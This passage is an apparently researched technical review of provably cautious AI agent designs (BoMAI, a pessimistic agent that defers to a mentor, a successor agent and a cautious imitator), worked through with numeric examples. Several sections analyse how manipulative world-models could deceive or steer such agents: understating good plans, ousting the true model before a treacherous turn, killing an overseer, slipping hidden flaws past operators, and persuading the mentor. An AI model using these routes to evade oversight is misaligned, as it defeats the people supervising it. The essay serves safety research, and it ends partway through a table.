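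BoMAI's space penalty makes the MAP limit even larger. With β = 0.5, each extra cell of memory that μ needs doubles the MAP limit but adds only 0.69 to the mixture limit. Planning with the mixture would avoid going through a long series of wrong models, but Theorem 5 covers only planning with a single model.

### The informal case for early safety

Cohen and colleagues say they can offer only informal claims about the period before BoMAI is almost certainly unambitious. One is the intuition that BoMAI doesn't eventually become unambitious by accident, which suggests that the same forces push it in this direction throughout its life.

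The queue of false models is a counterexample to this kind of inference, because the MAP predictor is certain to be right from step 1,024 onward but is wrong at every earlier step. Cohen agreed in 2019 that the intuition would be misleading if alien superintelligences could control BoMAI in the early period, though he didn't think they would.

A more specific claim is that BoMAI should learn that an open door ends the episode's reward long before it forms elaborate plans for the outside world. The mentor can teach it about the door repeatedly early on, whereas BoMAI never observes the outside world directly. By the time it forms such plans, it should already know that they can't increase its reward.

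The first part of this is plausible. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that rewards will continue after the door opens. Twenty early exits, each followed by zero reward, would reduce its weight by a factor of about a million relative to a model that always predicts zero.

But the drill doesn't help against the tampered-memory model, which also predicts zero reward after the door opens unless somebody later changes the stored record. If nobody changes the record after the early exits, those exits provide no evidence against that model. They also provide no evidence against a manipulative model that predicts the zero rewards correctly.

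The second part is less secure, because BoMAI may become superhuman long before its model is accurate enough for the theorem to apply. When Christiano asked about the design's usefulness, Cohen himself said he expected BoMAI to start with rough models of its surroundings and to far surpass human performance while still using them, since people also get by with very rough models of one another.

Christiano argued that if an algorithm becomes safe in the limit only because it has become hopelessly uncompetitive, the limit is a poor guide to its earlier behaviour. Cohen agreed with the principle but didn't think BoMAI's benignity depended on its becoming uncompetitive. The proof, at least, does depend on something similar, because it requires predictions that are nearly perfect over the entire future, and the model that makes them may need an enormous amount of memory and evidence.

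### Letting the mentor run the first episodes

Cohen considered having the mentor choose all the actions for the first E episodes, hoping that BoMAI would take over only once it was safe. The 2019 proof guaranteed a benign model only after two thresholds had passed. After episode i′, BoMAI had rejected the simple tampered-memory models, and after episode i″, its model was accurate on-policy.

A large enough E would exceed i′, so BoMAI would have rejected those models before it took control. But increasing E also increases i″.

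For example, suppose a rival model starts 100 bits ahead of μ and correctly predicts everything that happens when the mentor is in charge. It makes false predictions about the texts that BoMAI prefers, so it loses one bit of its lead in each episode that BoMAI runs. Without an initial mentor period, BoMAI acts on the rival's false predictions in episodes 1 to 100. If the mentor runs the first million episodes, BoMAI acts on them in episodes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100 instead.

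The mentor period still helps eliminate models that are wrong about what the mentor does and teach BoMAI about the door. In the final design, it adds little at the memory threshold, because a harsh space penalty has probably already dealt with that. The accuracy threshold remains, and the designers can't observe when BoMAI has reached it.

Cohen thought that with a large enough E, BoMAI would be benign when it first took control but might then stop being benign for a time. He found this less worrying because BoMAI, like a self-driving car, would be dangerous in that period only if it were confused. He couldn't think of a dangerous model that would plausibly take the lead then, but he gave this little weight because it had taken him months to notice the tampered-memory model.

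The comparison with a self-driving car is reasonable for accidental errors, most of which would make BoMAI's answers useless. The comparison doesn't work for a manipulative model, which may be the example Cohen was looking for. The model's inhabitants could predict the mentor's episodes correctly a million times and then make false predictions only about the text they want the operator to read.

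## The pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious because it judges every policy by how badly that policy might turn out. The agent's guarantee holds from its first action onward and doesn't require a sealed room, whereas BoMAI's guarantee requires one and begins at an unknown time.

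The agent has no episodes and plans over an unlimited future, in which later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is

V = (1 − γ) · E[ r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + … ],

where r₀ is the next reward and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ keeps V between 0 and 1. An agent with this objective has all the usual reasons to seek power, so its safety has to come from how it uses its world-models.

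### Planning for the worst case

At every step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and adds them to a top set, starting with the highest-weighted, until their combined weight exceeds b, the pessimism level. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest value in any model in the top set, and the agent prefers the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

Suppose the agent is choosing between policies A and B, and three models have nearly all the posterior weight.

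| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν₁ | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| ν₂ | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ν₃ | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0 |

With b = 0.5, the top set contains only ν₁, so the agent plans like a MAP agent and picks B. With b = 0.85, the set also includes ν₂, and B still has the better worst case (0.8 versus 0.6). With b = 0.95, ν₃ joins the set and reduces B's pessimistic value to 0, so the agent picks A. An agent that averaged over its models would still pick B, because B's average value is at least 0.78 and A's is at most 0.67.

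A model's posterior weight determines only whether it is included in the set. Within the set, a model with a weight of 0.07 counts as much as one with a weight of 0.60. Adding a model to the set can lower a policy's worst-case value but never raise it, which also limits the effect a manipulative model can have.

### When the agent defers

An agent that assumes the worst about anything new will not explore, so it needs a mentor to show it what works. Like BoMAI, it has a prior over the mentor's possible policies and updates it only when the mentor acts. At each step, it decides who will act as follows:

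1. It draws one mentor policy and one world-model at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculates X, the value of that policy in that model.
2. It calculates Y, the highest pessimistic value of any policy.
3. It draws a random positive number Z, from the same distribution at every step.
4. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise, the agent follows its own policy.

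Z must have some chance of being smaller than any given positive number, so that even a slight advantage for the mentor sometimes leads the agent to defer. It must also have some chance of exceeding 1. Since X is never above 1, this gives the agent some chance of acting for itself whenever Y is positive. Cohen and Hutter suggest drawing Z uniformly between 0 and 2. With that choice, if X = 0.7 and Y = 0.4, the agent defers with probability 0.15.

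The pessimistic agent defers to its mentor one action at a time, when the mentor might get more reward than the agent is confident of getting itself, whereas BoMAI gives a human control of whole episodes when it expects to learn from them.

If Y = 0, every policy earns nothing in at least one model in the top set, and the agent always defers. To keep the agent from deferring forever, the people who provide the rewards must never give less than some fixed positive amount. The agent still considers a reward of 0 possible but never receives one. Cohen adds in a plain-language summary, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), that breaking this rule would invalidate only the performance results, not the safety result.

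### Matching the mentor's reward

The performance results assume that rewards respect this minimum, and that the agent gives positive prior weight to the true environment μ and to the mentor's true policy. Then, with probability 1:

- any shortfall in the value of the agent's policy, compared with the mentor's, tends to zero
- the probability that the agent defers also tends to zero.

The proof starts from the fact that every model in the top set eventually predicts accurately what will happen under the agent's actual behaviour. Suppose the mentor's policy repeatedly regained an advantage of 0.07. The agent would keep deferring with at least some fixed probability, sometimes for many steps in a row, so the models in the top set would come to predict accurately what the mentor's policy earns over the next k steps. If the advantage came from those k steps, the agent would prefer to do the same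 thing itself. The advantage would therefore have to come from later rewards, however large k is. But with γ = 0.9, all the rewards after the first 26 steps are worth at most 0.065, which is less than 0.07.

Neither result gives a rate. The theorem allows queries to the mentor to become ever rarer without stopping, so it doesn't establish Rohin Shah's claim, made in a comment on Cohen's summary, that the agent queries the mentor finitely many times. As with BoMAI, the mentor in the comparison also inherits any damage the agent has already done.

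Cohen and Hutter prove in a toy case that the agent can do better than its mentor. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between *heads*, which earns a reward of 1, and *tails*, which earns 0.5. Whatever the value of b, the agent chooses *heads* more than half the time in the long run.

### Events without precedent

The safety result concerns events, where an event is any set of histories that end in an action. An event happens when the latest action puts the history in the set. Examples are "The agent has just pressed the red button" and Cohen's "Everyone is probably about to be dead".

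Cohen and Hutter prove that for every event E of limited computational complexity and every δ > 0, there is a pessimism level b < 1 at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never causes E unless the mentor has already caused it. Cohen's Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), states the result for any given novel event "that a mentor would never cause".

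The proof relies on a world-model, μ_E, that copies the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Suppose pressing the red button has a true value of 0.9 and ordinary work has a true value of 0.6. Pressing the button has a value of 0 in μ_E, so its pessimistic value is also 0 if μ_E is in the top set. The agent then doesn't press the button, because it prefers any policy with a positive pessimistic value, and if there is none, Y = 0 and the mentor acts.

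Experience can't remove this warning, because μ and μ_E make identical predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their weights, c = w(μ_E)/w(μ), stays constant. This helps the designers here, though in BoMAI the same fact prevents observations from refuting the tampered-memory model.

The designers don't have to define E or even think of it, because a large enough b puts a model like μ_E in the top set for every sufficiently simple event that hasn't happened yet, harmless or not.

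### What the model class must contain

The proof works only if μ_E is one of the agent's world-models. So for every event E the designers want to cover, a model class that contains the true environment must also contain the version of it that stops giving reward once E happens.

Cohen and Hutter achieve this by including every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. For example, suppose the class allows any total running time that is polynomial in the number of steps t. If checking for E at step t takes t² operations, the checks up to step t take at most t³ operations in total. Adding this to the running time of μ gives another polynomial, so μ_E is also in the class. In general, the theorem covers events whose check at step t takes no more than 1/t of a permitted total running time.

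This is easier to accept than BoMAI's Space Requirements Assumption, because the designers choose the class and can make sure it is closed. The remaining assumption about the world is that μ is in the class. Allowing every computable world-model makes that assumption weaker and covers every event that a program can recognize, but it also makes the agent's posterior uncomputable.

### How large b has to be

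It is simplest to begin with the pessimism level that keeps the true environment in the top set. Suppose the next observation and reward are x. Let μ(x) and ξ(x) be the probabilities that the true environment and the Bayes mixture gave to x. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior weight of μ by μ(x)/ξ(x), so it multiplies the reciprocal, 1/w(μ | h), by ξ(x)/μ(x). Since x really comes from μ, the average of this factor is

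Σ μ(x) · ξ(x)/μ(x) = Σ ξ(x) ≤ 1,

where the sums run over every x that μ considers possible. The reciprocal therefore never increases in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale, as Cohen and colleagues also prove for BoMAI. Ville's inequality turns this fact into a usable figure. The probability that the reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of μ never falls below δ · w(μ). Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, state the bound in this form and show that it is tight.

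If the top set left out μ, its combined weight would be at most 1 − δ · w(μ). When b is above this figure, the set can't reach b without μ. The condition b > 1 − δ · w(μ) is therefore enough to keep the true environment in the top set for the agent's whole life, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If μ has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ is 0.01, then b must be at least 1 − 7.9 × 10⁻³³.

The precedent theorem requires more than this because μ_E must stay in the set, and its prior weight is only c · w(μ). Cohen and Hutter's bound on the probability of failure is (1 − b) / (c · w(μ)), so b must be at least 1 − δ · c · w(μ). If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit, and the code that checks for E adds 50 bits, then c = 2⁻⁵⁰.

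| Model to keep in the top set | Prior weight | Share the set may leave out (1 − b) | Nines in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻³³ | 32 |
| μ_E, with a 50-bit check | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 47 |
| μ_E, with a 200-bit check | 2⁻³⁰⁰ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹³ | 92 |

A value of b that works for one event also works for all events with an equal or higher c, and the probability of failure doesn't add up across them. All the guarantees depend on one condition, that the posterior weight of μ never falls too low.

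Cohen and Hutter argue that the factor w(μ) is less of a problem than it seems, because the mentor could choose the first N actions and the posterior after those steps would become the new prior. If this raises the weight of μ to 0.5, b = 0.995 is enough to keep μ in the top set with 99% probability. But keeping μ_E there with a 50-bit check still requires 1 − b to be about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The mentor's demonstrations can't reduce this 50-bit penalty, because steps on which E doesn't happen are no evidence for or against μ_E.

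### How much is left to the mentor

Such high values of b make the agent extremely passive. Any action the agent takes at step t makes the event "this is step number t" happen for the first time. By the precedent theorem, the agent probably won't cause this event, so the mentor must choose the action at step t. The agent defers because the top set contains a model in which all reward stops at step t, which makes Y = 0.

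This conclusion follows from Cohen and Hutter's theorem, though they don't draw it themselves. A code that marks where each number ends can specify any number up to about 2³⁹ in 50 bits. An agent pessimistic enough to respect every 50-bit event will therefore probably leave roughly its first 550 billion actions to the mentor, which takes about 17,000 years at one action per second. A test for human extinction would surely need more than 50 bits, which is only about six characters of text, and each extra bit nearly doubles the wait.

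The designers could exclude world-models that stop giving reward at a fixed step. But then they would be deciding in advance which events matter, and the design's main attraction is that they don't have to.

In the michaelcohen post, Cohen concedes he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and it might never become much better than a person.

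Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that the agent would be useful. With b = 0.99, it should exploit any pattern in its observations that is at least 99% likely to be real, and people probably overlook such patterns very often. This is plausible, but at b = 0.99 the precedent theorem guarantees nothing about an event unless μ_E has a prior weight above 0.01. The argument for usefulness and the proof of safety therefore apply to very different settings of b.

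They also argue informally for safety at lower values of b. Suppose one model bases reward on how satisfied the operators are, and another on which keys someone presses. Seizing the keyboard has a high value in the keyboard model but a low one in the satisfaction model, so an agent with both in its top set has little reason to do it. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about a model that predicts harm and one that predicts only recorded harm.

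This argument works only if the satisfaction model has enough posterior weight to enter the top set, which no theorem guarantees. Cohen and Hutter advise taking the worrying argument about keyboards more seriously than the reassuring one.

Bengio and colleagues ran a small experiment to test how caution affects an agent's survival and reward. In each episode, an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward that was too high set off an "explosion" that killed the agent and ended the episode. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated danger was too high under at least one model in a top set. Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail with the largest top sets blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With the smallest top sets, the agent often died. With top sets of intermediate size, this worst-case guardrail performed about as well as one that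 averaged over all the models, and sometimes did worse on both deaths and reward.

### Disasters the theorem allows

The precedent theorem covers only actions that *immediately* make an event happen. Suppose the agent can light a fuse that leads to an explosion 30 steps later, and E is "an explosion has just occurred". Lighting the fuse earns 0.9 per step until the explosion, while leaving it alone earns 0.7 per step forever. In μ_E, all reward stops after the explosion, but with γ = 0.9 lighting the fuse is still worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.9³⁰) = 0.86, so the agent lights it unless another model in the top set assigns that action a low enough value to prevent this. When the explosion comes, every policy has a pessimistic value of 0, so the mentor chooses the next action and the theorem isn't violated.

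Cohen addresses delayed harm by treating "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause E with probability at least p" as an event too. If this event is in the permitted class, a large enough b covers it. But recognizing it may require simulating the world far into the future, so it can be more complex than E and fall outside the class.

A corollary does rule out causing E as a step toward later reward. When μ_E is in the top set, every history in which E happens has zero pessimistic value from that point on. The agent might still accept the explosion as a side effect.

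The coin-tossing mentor reveals a different gap. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether the actions come from a fair coin or from one slightly biased toward heads. Let E be the event in which this observer becomes 99% sure of the bias. If the mentor chose every action, E would have about a 1% chance of ever happening. With the pessimistic agent in charge, E is certain to happen eventually if the suspected bias is small enough, because the agent prefers heads. Yet for a large enough b, the precedent theorem implies that the action that convinces the observer is probably an ordinary toss by the mentor, made after the agent has brought the record close to the threshold.

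The mentor must therefore avoid causing a catastrophe in every situation the agent might create, not only when left alone.

Another corollary is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program in the permitted class can recognize such actions. The corollary covers only actions that the mentor has exactly zero probability of taking. This limits the guarantee, because a human mentor probably has some tiny chance of typing almost anything.

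### A simpler successor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the top set with a change to the reward scale. Its agent plans with the ordinary Bayes mixture over a universal prior. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models can also predict a reward of −L, where L is a large number. A mentor takes over whenever the best expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times, which become rarer as the agent gains experience.

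For every world-model in the mixture, there is a version that behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Just before E first happens, these versions have at least a share s of the posterior. An action that causes E therefore has an expected value of at most 1 − (L + 1) · s. With s = 0.001 and L = 3,000, this is about −2, so the agent won't take the action.

The share s depends only on how complex E is, so the safety guarantee doesn't depend on w(μ). Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does. This holds with certainty, not just with probability 1 − δ.

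The new agent also remains cautious after E first happens. If L is 1,000 times larger than the required minimum, E has to happen at least 36 times before the agent's own policy can cause it. The 2020 theorem offers no protection once E has happened.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a rate of learning, which the 2020 paper lacks. The expected number of the first T steps at which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

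The step-number problem remains because "this is step t" is also a simple event for this agent. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the expected number of steps at which low expected value forces the agent to defer is at most L · ln(1/w(μ)) / (1 − γ). For L = 2⁵⁰, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this limit is about 8 × 10¹⁸ steps. A complicated environment no longer weakens the safety guarantee, but it raises the limit on how long the agent may depend on its mentors.

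## Whether manipulative models can only make a pessimistic agent more cautious

A simple argument suggests that the worst a manipulative world-model can do to the pessimistic agent is make it ask for help too often. Adding such a model to the top set can't raise any policy's worst-case value, so it can't raise Y, the highest worst-case value of any available policy. For a given X, the sampled value of the mentor's policy, lowering Y can only make the agent defer more.

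This claim is partly correct. As long as the true environment is in the top set, a plan's worst-case value is never higher than its true value, so manipulative models can't get the agent to choose a bad plan by predicting a high reward for it. BoMAI lacks this protection because it plans with a single model. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 discussion of a related agent, Cohen suggested that the pessimistic agent may already have solved the inner alignment problem, which here means a learning algorithm trusting a hypothesis that contains a reasoner with its own goals. He added that he and Hutter hadn't proved finite error bounds for the pessimistic agent.

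The argument fails because the agent also compares plans with one another. A model that lowers the worst cases of some plans more than others can change which plan the agent ranks first.

### Making the other plans look bad

The numerical examples in this section are not from Cohen and Hutter's paper. Suppose the top set contains the true environment and one manipulative model, whose inhabitants want the agent to follow plan B.

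| Plan | Value in the true environment | Value in the manipulative model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| What the mentor would do | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The agent would follow A without the manipulative model, but with it the agent follows B and doesn't defer. X is 0.65 if the agent samples the true environment and 0.05 if it samples the manipulative model, both below 0.70. So the inhabitants have chosen the agent's plan without making the agent more cautious.

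They do this entirely by understating the alternatives. Their value of 0.90 for B has no effect, because B's value in the true environment is lower.

The agent loses only 0.05 by switching and still does better than the mentor, so the performance theorem doesn't rule this out. The danger is B's side effects, since the inhabitants can pick whichever of many nearly equal plans has the side effects they want. Experience won't correct the low value for A as long as nobody tries A.

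The inhabitants can temporarily steer the agent toward a plan that is worse than the mentor's. If B's true value were 0.55, the agent would defer only when the random number Z was below 0.10, which happens at most 5% of the time when Z is uniform between 0 and 2. Once the mentor acts, the mentor's plan earns more reward than the manipulative model predicted, so the model loses weight.

Cohen and Hutter's online summary suggests a practical approximation in which an adversary looks for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. Such an adversary could steer the agent in the same way, by looking harder for objections to some plans than to others.

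### When manipulators want different things

Steering becomes harder if the top set contains manipulators with conflicting goals. Suppose a second manipulative model gives 0.90 to another plan, C, and 0.10 to everything else, while the first model gives C 0.10. The worst case is now 0.10 for each of A, B and C. If the agent samples the true environment, it defers with probability (0.65 − 0.10) / 2, or 27.5%. The manipulators block one another and the agent becomes more cautious, so the simple argument is right in this case.

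Cohen argued in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that manipulators would share a strategy but have different goals, so they would need to make different false predictions. A commenter replied that they might still cooperate, because each might rather see a random manipulator succeed than have the operators shut everything down. Cohen thought that most manipulators would see almost no value in either outcome.

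But manipulators with different final goals may choose the same first step. In the same discussion, the researcher Koen Holtman gave the example of a human who works beside an agent and will smash it with a hammer if it misbehaves. The agent's hypotheses about the human's policy contain planners with many different goals, all of which predict good behaviour until the human is distracted. They then all choose the same action, which kills the human, and their plans differ only after that. Removing an overseer or gaining access to a network would help with a wide range of goals, so manipulators are most likely to agree on plans of this kind.

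### Adding a model that punishes the event

The precedent theorem relies on μ_E, a punishing model in which all reward stops once an unprecedented event E happens. Suppose the first action of plan B would cause E, and the pessimism level b is high enough to put μ_E in the top set.

| Plan | True environment | Manipulative model | Punishing model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
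| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| What the mentor would do | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The agent no longer follows B. Y is now 0.10, so the agent defers with probability 27.5% whenever it samples the true environment or the punishing model. Otherwise it follows A, which really is the best plan, and the rewards are evidence against the manipulative model. The inhabitants could make the agent always defer by having their model assign a value of 0 to every plan except B, but the first positive reward would then eliminate that model.

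The punishing model responds only to novelty, so it protects only against unprecedented events that a short program can recognize. Manipulative models could therefore still cause harm through other events.

If E has happened before, the first positive reward after it eliminates the punishing model. The punishing model may also have too little weight to enter the top set if only a long program can recognize E.

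In both cases, the remaining protection comes from the plan's value in honest models, which predict reward. Harm that the operators don't notice, or that occurs after they have given their rewards, may not lower this value. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can lead to very bad states even if reward only rarely differs from what the designers want. Manipulators would have a reason to seek out those cases.

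Suppose the mentor has recommended computer code hundreds of times, and B recommends code with a hidden flaw. The event "the agent recommends code" has a precedent, and although "the agent recommends code with this kind of flaw" has none, a program that recognizes the flaw may need thousands of bits. An operator who misses the flaw gives full reward, so neither the punishing models nor the honest ones lower B's worst case.

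This protection also shrinks over time. Each new kind of action the mentor takes sets a precedent and eliminates the models that punish it, so a wider range of ordinary-looking plans becomes available to manipulative models.

### When the truth falls outside the top set

So far, we have assumed that the true environment is in the top set. Manipulative models can do much more if their combined posterior weight is large enough to keep it out.

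Suppose b is 0.95. Five manipulative models have a posterior weight of 0.1 each, the true environment has 0.01, and 490 other models have 0.001 each. The manipulative models cover only half of the weight, so the agent keeps adding models, starting with the true environment. The 490 other models then predict badly and lose almost all their weight, while the manipulative models match the true environment exactly. The manipulative models now have a combined weight of 0.98, and the true environment has 0.02. Because 0.98 is more than b, the agent stops after the five manipulative models and leaves out the true environment.

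The true environment has dropped out of the top set even though its weight has almost doubled. The manipulative models can now all assign a value of 0.9 to a plan that would really earn 0.2 and cause irreversible harm, and no model in the top set gives it a lower value. The agent doesn't defer to the mentor, because even the mentor's true value of 0.65 is below 0.9.

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", described this strategy in the 2021 discussion for a related imitator. Deceptive models would match the true model's predictions until the true model dropped out of the top set, the models the learner consults. Then they would all make treacherous predictions at once. Cohen replied that the true model's posterior weight tends not to fall, so he didn't see how deceptive models could push it out of the set. He added that the scenario can't happen if the designers make the top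 set large enough.

For the pessimistic agent, the second reply is stronger. The example shows that the true model can gain weight and still leave the set, but with b = 0.99 the agent would have kept it. Cohen and Hutter's theorem requires a much higher level, at which the true model probably stays in the set forever.

The punishing models are easier to exclude because each has only a small fraction of the true environment's weight. The next table assumes that the true environment has a weight of 0.02 and that recognizing E takes 50 extra bits, so the punishing model has a weight of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

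| Share the top set may leave out (1 − b) | Models sure to be in the set | What manipulators can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Neither | Overstate bad plans and understate good ones |
| 10⁻⁶ | True environment | Understate good plans |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | True environment and punishing model | Understate good plans, but not to bring about E for the first time |

A designer who lowers b to make the agent more useful therefore loses protection against novel events long before the agent stops considering the true world-model. How low b can safely go depends on the manipulative models' share of the posterior, which nobody knows how to estimate with confidence.

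### Keeping the agent dependent on its mentor

A high pessimism level b makes it easier for manipulative models to prolong deferral, because any model with posterior weight above 1 − b is certain to be in the top set. If 1 − b = 10⁻¹⁸, a model with just over that weight can affect a plan's worst case as much as the true environment can.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero, so manipulative models can't keep the agent deferring at a constant rate forever. Forcing a deferral with certainty requires Y = 0, so for every policy, some model in the top set must be certain that the next reward will be 0. If the mentor then acts and the operator gives a positive reward, at least one model in the set is eliminated.

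But there may be very many models to eliminate. About 10¹⁸ models could each have a weight of 10⁻¹⁸, and if each forced one deferral, the deferrals would last 32 billion years at one action per second. This is an extreme case, but even imperfectly coordinated manipulative models could delay the agent for longer than people would wait.

A single model can cause a long delay more easily by predicting a small risk of disaster at every step. Suppose it agrees with the true environment, except that it gives every step a 0.1% chance of ending all reward forever. With a discount factor of 0.999, this roughly halves the value of every plan. A's worst case falls from 0.75 to 0.375, so the agent defers about 14% of the time if it almost always samples the true environment. Each step without a disaster lowers the log of the model's weight by only 0.0014 bits. If the model started with a weight of 0.02,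 it would take about 37,500 steps to fall to 10⁻¹⁸, and the mentor would have to act about 5,200 times. With a discount factor of 0.999999 and a risk of one in a million per step, both numbers would be 1,000 times larger.

This matters only if deferring can be unsafe. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, sketched a related algorithm in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. She assumed that replacing a safe action with a question to the user can't make things unsafe, but said that people "can and should" question this assumption. Christiano asked whether all aligned systems might stop and wait at the same time. If thousands of copies of a pessimistic agent shared a prior and similar experience, one manipulative model could make them all defer to their mentors during the same emergency. A commenter on Cohen and Hutter's summary remarked that extreme circumstances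 can't prompt this kind of conservative agent to take extreme action.

### Averaging the worst cases

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with a collaborator who writes as Diffractor, also uses worst cases but combines them differently. Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, describes hypotheses that consist of a whole set of environments. One set might contain every environment in which every other bit is 0, with no claim about the remaining bits. An imaginary adversary called Murphy chooses the worst environment in each set, and the agent averages the results. In simplified form, the score of a policy π is

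score(π) = Σ ζ(i) · (lowest value of π in any environment in set i),

where ζ(i) is the prior weight of hypothesis i.

In the discussion under Diffractor's post, a commenter asked about a meteor that might kill the agent at any moment. The reply was that a hypothesis in which every action leads to the same doom adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the choice. If such a hypothesis had a weight of 10%, A's score would fall from 0.75 to 0.675 and B's from 0.70 to 0.63, and the agent would still choose A. But the pessimistic agent with b = 0.95 would have the doom model in its top set and defer.

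Averaging also limits steering. In the first example, if the true environment and the manipulative model were separate hypotheses, the manipulative model would need a weight of about 5.9% to make B's score higher than A's, whereas the pessimistic agent can switch to B because of a model with a weight just above 1 − b. But averaging doesn't help if the manipulative model is one of the environments in a heavily weighted set, because Murphy can then choose it.

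Under averaging, however, a punishing model with 2⁻⁵⁰ of the true environment's weight would barely change B's average, so it wouldn't prevent an unprecedented event. The worst-case rule lets even models with tiny weights block a plan, whether they are punishing or manipulative. Manipulative models with small weights can also sway Ebtekar and Cohen's successor agent, which averages over its models but lets them predict a reward of −L. With L = 3,000, a manipulative model with a weight of 0.001 could lower A's average by about 3 and leave B's almost unchanged.

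### A mentor who makes mistakes or changes

Even a perfectly cautious agent is only as safe as the mentor it defers to, and the precedent theorem doesn't limit what the mentor does. If each of the mentor's actions has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5% over 5,200 actions, and one is almost certain over 5.2 million. A person working without the agent would run the same risk per action, but manipulative models that prolong deferral increase the number of actions the mentor takes.

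A mentor's mistake also sets a precedent. If the mentor once connects the computer to an outside network and nothing bad happens, the agent may later do the same at a worse moment. Kosoy pointed out in the 2021 discussion that "user takes action a" and "AI takes action a" are physically different events. A person who sends a risky instruction might realize this a minute later and withdraw the instruction, but the agent might not. The pessimistic agent's world-models can't directly represent this difference, because the history they receive doesn't record who chose each action.

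Cohen and Hutter treat the mentor's policy as fixed, but the agent can still influence the mentor, because the mentor responds to a history that includes the agent's actions. Suppose the mentor would normally have a one-in-a-million chance of connecting the computer to the network. After a week of reassuring reports from the agent, the chance might be one in ten. Each report has precedents, so no punishing model blocks it, and manipulative models can steer the agent toward the most persuasive reports. If the mentor then connects the computer, this counts as the mentor's action under the theorem, and the guarantee still holds.

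The theorem may not cover "the agent sends a report that makes the mentor likely to connect the network", even if we treat it as an event in its own right, because recognizing the event requires predicting the mentor's response, which may be too complex. This approach has the same weakness for delayed harm.

Holtman gives an extreme example of this problem, in which the agent kills the human and its later requests for help get only empty replies. Only hypotheses that predict empty replies survive, so the agent in effect concludes that the human's policy had always led to this outcome. Holtman suggested using causal models to study how an agent changes the person it learns from.

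## The cautious imitator and the price of a finite-time guarantee

The pessimistic agent ranks plans, so manipulative models can steer it by making some plans look worse than others. An agent that only copies a trusted person does not rank plans or maximize reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes such an imitator and proves limits on its errors that hold from its first action. The person it copies, called the demonstrator, takes over for a single action whenever the agent asks, as the mentor does.

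Earlier theorems about imitation all assumed that the environment restarts after every episode, as it would for a driving agent that gets a new car after each crash. The cautious imitator's environment never restarts, and both the environment and the demonstrator may behave randomly and in ways that depend on the whole history.

### Acting only on agreement

The idea of acting only when all plausible hypotheses agree is older. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes learners that either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". *Reliable prediction* applies the idea to AI alignment, with a system that predicts a person's answers when it can do so reliably and otherwise collects more data from the person.

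The drawback of this rule is easy to see when every hypothesis predicts one definite action. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses about a person and one is correct. A learner that acts only when all the remaining hypotheses agree never makes a mistake, but each question may eliminate just one hypothesis, so it may have to ask 1,023 questions. A learner that follows the majority makes at most ten mistakes, any of which could be catastrophic, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

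People don't behave so predictably, and one observation rarely eliminates a hypothesis about a person who acts partly at random. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for agreement about probabilities, using the lowest value in a top set, as the pessimistic agent does. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy by posterior weight, which it updates only on steps where the demonstrator acted.
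2. It puts a hypothesis in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns to it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, it queries the demonstrator, who chooses the action.

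Suppose the demonstrator can either reply to a message or wait, and α is 0.1, so both of the imitator's hypotheses are in the top set.

| | Posterior weight | Reply | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
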